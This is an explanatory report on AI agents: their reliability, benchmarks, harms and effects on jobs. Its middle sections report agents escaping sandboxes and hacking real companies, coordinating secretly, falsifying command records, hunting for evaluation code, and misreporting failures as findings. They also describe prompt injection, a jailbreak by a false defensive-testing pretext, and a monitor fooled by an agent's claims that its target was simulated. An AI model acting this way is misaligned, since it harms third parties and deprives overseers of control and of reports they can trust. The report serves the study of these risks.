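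The figures below for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's results on its older task suite, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from the March 2026 note in which METR compared ways of analysing its data. The ratios and the 80% horizon in the third row are calculated from the published numbers.

| Model and method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
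|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Opus 4.6, standard curve | 12 h | About 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| Opus 4.6, adjusted, with one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.19 |

All five ratios are well below Ord's 0.32. An employer who applied Ord's ratio to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would expect 80% success on tasks of nearly four hours, but METR's standard estimate is a little over one hour.

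Part of the gap arises because agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes METR's curve too shallow. METR showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Across the other reasonable curves METR tried, the 50% horizon fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%. If a single curve produced both of these maximum changes, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be about 0.3, so the data do not quite rule out Ord's model.

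Most of the evidence suggests that success falls more slowly with task length than it would under Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate. Under that model, an agent that succeeded on 99% of two-minute tasks would succeed on 86% of 30-minute ones, but Nguyen and Fithian found almost no difference in difficulty over that range. A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an AI. Agents fail the hardest ones whether they are short or long, and rarely fail the rest, however long they take. The failure rate then appears to fall with length, even if an agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works on a given task.

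### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Tests often give an agent several attempts at each task. Some developers report the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k). The share on which all *k* attempts succeed (pass^k) is usually much lower. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each of five independent attempts has a pass@5 of 99.8% and a pass^5 of 17%.

An agent can be judged by whether it succeeds at least once in several attempts or by whether it succeeds every time. The first measure is enough when someone can recognise a good result. A mathematician with a proof checker, for example, can run an agent 100 times and keep the one valid proof. A shop whose agent handles refunds needs the second measure, because it cannot discard the conversations that went badly. τ-bench, a 2024 test of simulated customer service, popularised this stricter measure.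 GPT-4o completed under half of the test's tasks on average, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on under a quarter of the retail tasks.

The average success rate does not determine either figure. The table compares two agents that both average 50%. One has an even chance on every task. The other follows the pattern METR found for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, where it always succeeded on a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the mixed third, the table uses an assumed success rate of 50%.

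| Result over six attempts | Even chance on every task | Pattern like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 98% | 66% |
| Success every time | 2% | 34% |

The second agent is more useful to an employer who can find out which third of the tasks it always completes. The employer may be able to find out by testing it a few times on each task, but only if the tasks stay the same.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, define reliability as consistent performance over time and under varying conditions. Their example is an agent that watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. They argue that the agent could fail even if it passed every test before deployment, because tests can't cover everything that can happen on a dock. They propose that one program flag unfamiliar inputs and another show an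 operator what the agent is doing, so the operator can decide whether to step in.

In early 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues proposed a broader set of measures covering four parts of reliability: whether an agent gives consistent results across runs, whether it copes with small changes to a task or its surroundings, whether its failures are predictable, and how much harm its errors do. For example, two agents may both complete 90% of a company's refunds, but if only one reports low confidence in the cases it gets wrong, staff can take over those cases, while the other agent's errors stay hidden until customers complain. Kapoor and colleagues found that recent gains in accuracy had brought only small improvements in reliability.

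### Tests that resemble paid work

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark that closely resembles hiring a freelancer. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 each. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

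When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports mid-2026 scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The testers had also improved the set-up, so the rise does not reflect better models alone. Each agent had up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised its work until it passed or the budget ran out.

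The failures can be hard to see. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a pointed oval stone in place of the rectangular one. Fable 5's version looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was a shapeless mass.

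Among these projects, agents succeeded no less often on the ones that took people longer, and if anything slightly more often. They could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly, but in minutes they finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A model based on failures per hour, like Ord's, is therefore of little use for comparing such different kinds of work.

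OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test models on work from 44 occupations. The models produce typical professional documents, such as a legal brief or a care plan, and experts in the same occupation compare each one with a human's version without knowing which is which. In the first round, experts rated the best model's work as good as the human's or better in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2, which is now several generations old.

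The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It grades an agent's change to a program on whether the program's maintainers would accept it into the shared code, which is a stricter standard than passing automatic tests. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison.

OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a computer through its screen. The original 2024 version set tasks in ordinary programs such as browsers and spreadsheets, and checked the results with scripts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. It reports 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*.

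Some organisations test agents on their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used tasks from their research group, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that employees have to meet. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

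OpenAI's own results were just as uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

### Why the scores differ so much

In late 2025, the best agents produced acceptable work in about half of GDPval's comparisons but in only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. A reader who saw only the first figure might think AI was about to replace professionals, while one who saw only the second might think it was useless to them.

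Much of the gap comes from the kind of work. GDPval's tasks mostly produce documents, which suit a language model, while many freelance projects need someone to operate design software and judge how the result looks or sounds. Broad tests also differ in the fields they cover. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Kan and colleagues' own test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on that test despite being weak at software engineering.

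Complete instructions also raise scores. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and relatively self-contained. Employees, by contrast, often have to find out what the client wants, who has the data and which earlier decisions still apply. Hong and colleagues required agents to gather some of this context themselves, and found that the agents did better on clearly defined work than on tasks that called for judgment or picking up a style from examples.

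The choice of judge can change a score by a factor of two or three. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on four older models, whose work human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of the time. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. Catching GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture required opening the 3D file in the right program, and agents that cannot use such programs well cannot reliably check work this way. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress, but its scores would mislead anyone estimating how much work agents can take over.

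Partial credit has an even larger effect. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work, even from an agent that met 65% of its requirements. The arithmetic of compounding errors applies here too. If a task had ten requirements and an agent had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. A client willing to fix the remaining problems may still get good value from such an agent, depending on how long it takes to find them.

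### Do benchmarks overstate usefulness or lag behind the models?

Benchmark scores may make agents look more useful than they are. Naam argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks because software can mark them. His comparison of METR-based forecasts with OpenAI's internal data implies that the company's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Yet they completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours. If the failure rate were constant over the length of a task, an agent that completed 46% of three-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks of around 50 minutes. An agent at OpenAI can therefore complete some long tasks and still fail too many short ones to work unsupervised.

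OpenAI's researchers do not have typical jobs, and some of their tasks may have been impossible for anyone, so even a perfect agent might have failed at some of them. But the results at Epoch were similar. In Hong's later test, even the two top scorers on Epoch's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks, fell short.

The opposite complaint is that tests lag behind the newest models. When Cotra revised her forecast in March, most of METR's tasks were already too easy for those models. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and skips some. Fable 5, which scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, came out in June, and Anthropic has replaced it twice since. The index's testers also capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, while Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents.

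Benchmarks can hide progress when their makers keep them difficult by removing tasks that have become easy. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The 65% average therefore excludes that task.

The evidence supports both complaints, because one is about how much of a job a score represents and the other is about how long the score stays current. A score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 does not mean that an agent can do nearly three quarters of office work. The best automation rate on freelance projects rose sixfold in less than a year, so it would be a mistake to plan for 2028 assuming that agents will still fail five out of six of them.

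An organisation deciding whether to use an agent can learn more from trials on its own tasks, as Benthall and Clark also advise, but it needs many of them. If an agent completes 20 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 consecutive trials without a failure, and a new model or a change in the work could mean starting again.

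## How acting changes the harm an AI system can do

A failure rate measures how often an agent goes wrong, but not how much damage follows. Suppose a chatbot and an agent both misread a shop's refund rules in one case out of a hundred. An employee who gets bad advice from the chatbot may notice the mistake before paying anyone, but the agent pays the refund itself.

### The argument for treating agents differently

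The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A chatbot's harm usually passes through a person who acts on its text.
2. An agent can cause harm directly.
3. An agent can act faster, and in more places, than people can review.
4. Safeguards built for text are therefore not enough.

A person who has to carry out a chatbot's advice can check it, ask someone else or do nothing. This gives some protection against a wrong payment or a deleted file, but people do follow advice without checking it much, like the analysts who usually chose whichever option a coding agent favoured. Having a person carry out the advice gives no protection when the conversation itself harms the user. In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Agents also converse, so they can cause this kind of harm as well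 as the harms that come from acting.

An agent can do direct harm only through what it can reach, so permissions can limit the damage. A refund agent that cannot pay more than 50 euros at a time cannot lose 5,000 euros in one payment, however badly it reasons. For narrow jobs, these limits may be enough. But many useful permissions are also dangerous, since an agent that answers email must be able to send it. The limits are also enforced by software, which can have faults. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a July test escaped a closed environment through previously unknown faults and then broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

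A limit of 50 euros per payment doesn't stop an agent from making 1,000 wrong payments before anyone checks. In the OpenAI incident, agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had three authors, who had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Software could review actions as fast as an agent takes them. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but they did not cover that test. Human review also had problems besides speed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.

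Automated review can fail as well. Anthropic tried a new monitor on the record of a run in which its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that they were simulated. The monitor relied on these statements and missed the attack.

Safeguards built for text include training a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its answers for dangerous content. They can miss a harmful sequence of actions if each step looks innocent, such as opening an email account or uploading a file. They still catch a good deal. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its commercial product Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main testing incidents. This is a reason to keep the existing safeguards and add tighter permissions, better isolation and review of whole runs.

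### Objectives taken too literally

People leave most of their wishes unsaid. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip for under 400 euros does not add that it must not cheat the hotel. An agent that tries hard to reach the stated outcome may do something the person would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

In an old example, an agent playing a boat-racing game earned rewards for hitting targets along the course. It learned to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. Chan (2026) reported a more worrying case for the Associated Press in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior and vows to track it*. An agent at OpenAI uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, so that it could get a citation from its browser. If the files had been confidential, the upload would have leaked them.

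Training can make this worse. If reinforcement learning rewards only finished tasks, an agent has little reason to report that a task is impossible. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI gave models impossible tasks by mistake, including one that depended on Google Drive links when the model had no internet access. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code over one training run, and that the training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI now rewards models for asking for clarification or stopping safely when they cannot do a task.

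### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. This is possible because the agent loop puts web pages and other results into the same context as the person's request. Developers train models to follow the person rather than a web page, but the training does not guarantee that they will. In the Hamburg example, a hotel's page could contain a sentence telling the agent to send the guest's calendar to a stranger. The danger is greatest when an agent reads outside material, has access to private data and can send information out.

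The problem is older than current agents. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts that a security researcher told OpenAI in early 2023 about a flaw that could leak a ChatGPT user's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, which Microsoft fixed that May by restricting which images the chat could load. OpenAI published a paper on its newer defences nearly three years after the researcher's report. Most people would have called both products chatbots, but loading an image from someone else's website is a small action that can leak information.

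One of OpenAI's defences is to ask the user to check a web address before an agent opens it, according to *How OpenAI Prevents URL-Based Data Exfiltration in ChatGPT AI Agents*. This depends on the user's attention, so it is weak if people approve requests as readily as Claude Code's users did. Keeping private data away from an agent that reads strangers' text is more dependable but makes the agent less useful.

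### Misuse by people with bad intentions

A chatbot can explain a hacking technique, but someone with skill and time still has to use it. An agent can do much of that work itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. The attackers had told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

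The agent could not fully replace a skilled team, because it overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work. Critics complained that Anthropic published no technical evidence that would let others investigate, and asked why Chinese spies would use an American company's product when they had Chinese models. The estimate of how much work the agent did therefore rests on Anthropic's word. The broader claim that agents can do more of the work of an attack is easier to accept, because the abilities that let an agent repair software for hours also help it attack software.

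### Many agents at once

Agents that behave acceptably on their own can behave differently in a group. They can pass on mistakes, combine their findings and persuade one another. The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case of this.

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve some data, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure what the models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible.

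Agents that got stuck discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. METR found that about 1,200 agents used it as a message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and one sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

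They seem to have hacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Many already had the right flag but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so days of hacking did not raise their scores.

One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to attack a real company. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. This resembles prompt injection without an outside attacker. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

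The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and many credentials from Hugging Face, and copied some private test data to a public page. They also got into an application run by a customer of another company, Modal, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

METR's account is independent, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the report. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, the investigators found small falsified passages in which agents had made it look as if they had run a different command. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on an agent's own record of its work.

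Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board, and that the company did not disclose this for weeks.

### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records, and Google and Meta later confirmed similar cases. The incidents below all happened in cybersecurity tests involving one outside firm, Irregular. The tests at Anthropic and Google were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find hidden data in a fictional company's systems. The machines should have had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected.

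| Model | Instructions | What it did | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Find the flag; this is a simulation with no internet access | Attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional one | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public software library | 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security firm's database |
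| Internal Anthropic research model | The same | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped | Unauthorised access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access |
| Google's Gemini, in three cases | Retrieve information from a fictional company | Entered three companies' systems | Reportedly took no information |
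| A Meta model | Not reported | Exploited a flaw in another company's service | Reportedly altered that company's internal systems |

The Gemini details come from Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) and Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). The fictional company in Google's test shared its name with a real one, and the model stopped once it identified its targets as real. Meta's case comes from Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

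The same testing firm was involved each time, so these cases are not independent evidence of how often agents escape. They do show that nobody was watching closely. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the two affected organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

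The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model's internet access was intentional.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task sent queries to a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. OpenAI had announced stronger controls a month earlier. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months. By then it had acknowledged dozens of other incidents since July. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

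### Misalignment, misconfiguration or both?

A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers and users don't intend. Better isolation would solve the problem if the incidents were caused only by misconfiguration, but if the models were also misaligned, they might do harm wherever isolation fails.

In July, Anthropic considered its three cases closer to an operational failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, also saw mainly a failure of containment. Kerns attributed the Google case to human error.

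Anthropic changed its view in September after a closer investigation. It now describes two faults in the models: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, or pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that its surroundings were fake, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026. To register an account, it tried to buy a phone number and looked for money to pay for it, then found a free email service. Anthropic later showed the same results, one at a time and without the earlier context, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. When Anthropic edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, the model mentioned possible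 harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence that the system was real was unambiguous.

The other two models Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 understood that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It went ahead much less often in reruns with hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped on its own once it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic reran it from different points in the record, it usually kept attacking, so the original stop may have been luck.

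Anthropic has reasons to play down such findings, although its revised account is more critical of its models than the first. The company found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It thinks its models are unlikely to act this way when nobody has asked them to attack anything. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

Both explanations seem to be right. The open connection explains how Anthropic's models reached real companies, but not why Mythos 5 went to such lengths to publish malicious software. Misconfiguration explains even less of the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's agents broke through the barrier. OpenAI blames both misaligned behaviour and missing safeguards, though its labels can obscure this. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company treated the Hugging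 Face case as a security incident because of its effects on security, but the wiki case as misalignment. These categories overlap because the same incident can be classified by the damage it caused or by the behaviour that led to it.

### Why rare failures can matter most

Such incidents are unusual. Most recorded agent actions are low-risk, and very few in Anthropic's usage data appeared irreversible. In its July review, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which a model might have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. A later search of 481 million records found one more incident, which was already known by then, and nothing else as serious.

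These rates are low partly because the models seldom had an opportunity to cause harm. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Both acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems.

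Rare failures can also account for most of the damage. Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions (all the figures are invented for illustration):

| Result | Actions | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 990,000 | 0 euros | 0 euros |
| Small mistake | 9,990 | 10 euros | 99,900 euros |
| Serious mistake | 10 | 100,000 euros | 1,000,000 euros |

Only one action in 100,000 is a serious mistake, but these mistakes cause 91% of the damage. Preventing a single serious mistake would avoid slightly more damage than preventing every small one. An inspector who checked 1,000 actions at random would probably find about ten small mistakes, but would have a 1% chance of seeing a serious one.

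The result depends on the assumed costs. If a serious mistake cost 5,000 euros instead, small mistakes would cause two thirds of the damage. A company therefore needs to know the worst thing its agents could do with their permissions, and it cannot learn this from an average over past actions.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as they hand over more control. They oppose building "fully autonomous" agents, which can write and run their own code without limits set in advance, but accept that less autonomous agents can be useful. To illustrate the value of human control, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People prevented a disaster by checking other warning systems.

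*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) is mainly about future systems that surpass humans. The paper argues that current training methods could give such agents unintended goals, including self-preservation, and that the agents might then deceive people or escape control. It proposes developing a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. The Scientist AI could also estimate whether an agent's next action was too dangerous to allow.

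One reply is that human control often protects less than the missile example suggests. The officers in 1980 had independent information and good reason to be careful, but paid testers in Anthropic's coding study approved most of the dangerous commands, while an automatic reviewer blocked most of them. Less human approval can mean less harm if something better replaces it. This is a reason not to rely on approvals, but it is not a reason to give up an off-switch or limits on what an agent can access.

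Another reply is that restraint by some developers would not stop others. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have abilities like its agents' soon, and says defenders will have to prepare for faster and better co-ordinated attacks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in building agents, but attackers are unlikely to observe a voluntary ban. Bengio's alternative has a related problem, because someone could run a question-answering system in a loop, asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Its developers would therefore have to control how others used it.

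The Hugging Face incident supports part of each argument. No person directed the attack, and once the agents were outside their limits, they did what Mitchell and colleagues feared. But OpenAI had intended to confine them, so a rule against deliberately building fully autonomous agents might not have covered the test. The incident better fits Bengio and colleagues' concern, since some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. But they were still trying to pass a test, and the records show little sign of a lasting goal beyond it.

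The case for a ban is weakest for agents in closed environments, such as a sandbox where the agent can reach only the copies of files it is converting. It is much stronger for agents with broad access to the internet, other people's systems or money, whose mistakes may be impossible to undo.

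## What agents change about work and employment

An agent that stays within its permissions and makes no mistakes can still leave a worker worse off if their employer no longer needs them. Predictions of how many people this will affect vary widely. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since said he had expected more displacement by now.

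The case for expecting agents to cost more jobs than chatbots has five premises:

1. A chatbot helps a worker who stays in the task.
2. An agent completes the whole task.
3. It does so for less than the worker's wage.
4. The employer can separate that task from the rest of the job.
5. Demand does not grow enough to absorb the labour saved.

If all five hold, employers need fewer people. If the fourth or fifth fails, agents may change what people do at work without reducing how many have jobs.

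Chatbots often do only part of a task, but they can sometimes do all of it. A client who only needs a letter translated, for example, can use a chatbot instead of hiring a translator. Agents can do the same for work that takes many steps, such as finding a fault in a shop's software, repairing it and testing the repair.

Agents can complete some whole tasks, although in mid-2026 the best one matched a professional on only 15.8% of freelance projects. People are also giving them larger pieces of work. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent on data analysis and written documents doubled to about 20%. The estimated freelance price of an average session's work rose by 27%, but a model produced these estimates, and they are more useful for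 comparing months than for measuring actual prices.

### When delegating a task pays

The third premise depends on more than the price of running an agent. Suppose that a person would charge *w* for a task. An agent's attempt costs *c*, checking the result costs *v*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the person does the task after all:

```
cost of delegating = c + v + (1 − p) · w
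it pays when         c + v + (1 − p) · w < w
which means          p > (c + v) / w
```

In a hypothetical example, a freelance bookkeeper charges 200 euros to sort out a shop's monthly accounts, and an agent's attempt costs 10 euros. If checking the agent's work takes 40 euros' worth of the owner's time, delegating to the agent is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If checking takes 120 euros' worth, the agent has to succeed more than 65% of the time.

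| | Checking costs 40 euros | Checking costs 120 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate needed | 25% | 65% |
| Expected cost if the agent succeeds 60% of the time | 130 euros | 210 euros |
| Success rate needed if an attempt costs only 1 euro | 20.5% | 60.5% |

The same agent, failing two times in five, saves the owner 70 euros when checking costs 40 euros and loses 10 when checking costs 120. Reducing the cost of checking from 120 to 40 euros lowers the success rate needed to break even by 40 percentage points, while making the agent ten times cheaper to run lowers it by only 4.5. Adoption therefore depends heavily on the cost of checking the work. This helps explain why agents spread early in software, where automatic tests do part of the checking. Cheap tasks are often poor candidates, because a 60-euro task with 50 euros of running and checking costs would need an 83% success rate to break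 even.

The formula assumes that the check catches every error. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots at writing programs for economic statistics. The agent removed almost all "loud" failures, in which the program does not run or leaves out results, but only about half of the "silent" ones, in which the program runs but returns a wrong number. Its runs cost 3.4 times as much as the chatbot's, but each additional correct answer cost only between $0.02 and $1.13. An agent can therefore be cheap and usually right, while most of its remaining errors are expensive to find.

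To include such errors, let *m* be the share of failures that the check misses and *L* the damage each one does:

```
cost of delegating = c + v + (1 − p) · [(1 − m) · w + m · L]
```

Suppose the bookkeeping agent succeeds 80% of the time and the 40-euro check misses half of its failures. If a missed error leads to a tax penalty of 2,000 euros, delegating costs 270 euros on average, compared with 90 if the owner caught every failure. Delegating stops saving money once a missed error costs more than 1,300 euros. The comparison slightly favors the bookkeeper, because it assumes the bookkeeper never makes mistakes.

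### Trials with programmers

Programmers are the best-studied users of agents. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they already knew. METR randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected to save time. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools were much weaker than today's agents.

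METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the tools may have made no difference.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Participants also had trouble recording their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some of the people METR most wanted to study.

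In a later survey by METR (2026), people using AI reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold increase in the value of their work. The difference may arise because agents make it easy to do things that were not worth doing before. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they remembered how badly the developers in the first trial had judged their own speed.

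Studies of firms avoid relying on people's impressions, but they have to find a fair comparison. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, published Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* on its website. The article describes a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, which found that firms merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became the default. According to LeadDev, the study compared 24 organisations with only eight similar ones that did not use the agent, and found no significant rise in code that had to be withdrawn soon afterwards. However, pull requests vary in size, and a programmer with an agent may split the same work into more of them.

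The gains may also fade. In *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?*, Hao He, Courtney Miller and colleagues (2025) found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor worked faster in the short term but had more complex code in the long term. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found large early gains only in projects where an agent was the first AI tool. Projects whose programmers already used an AI-equipped editor had less to gain. That study dated adoption from the first pull request with an agent's label, so it could have missed earlier, unlabelled use.

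### Who can direct an agent well

Workers who remain in a task must be able to tell the agent what to do. Anthropic's study of Claude Code rated each user's expertise in the task, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which rules the accounts must follow counts as an expert when asking for a program that applies those rules.

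In the study, a session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. These comparisons are between sessions of the same kind and estimated value in the same month.

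Occupation made less difference. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, but they may just be more likely to tell the agent it has done well, which counted as evidence of success.

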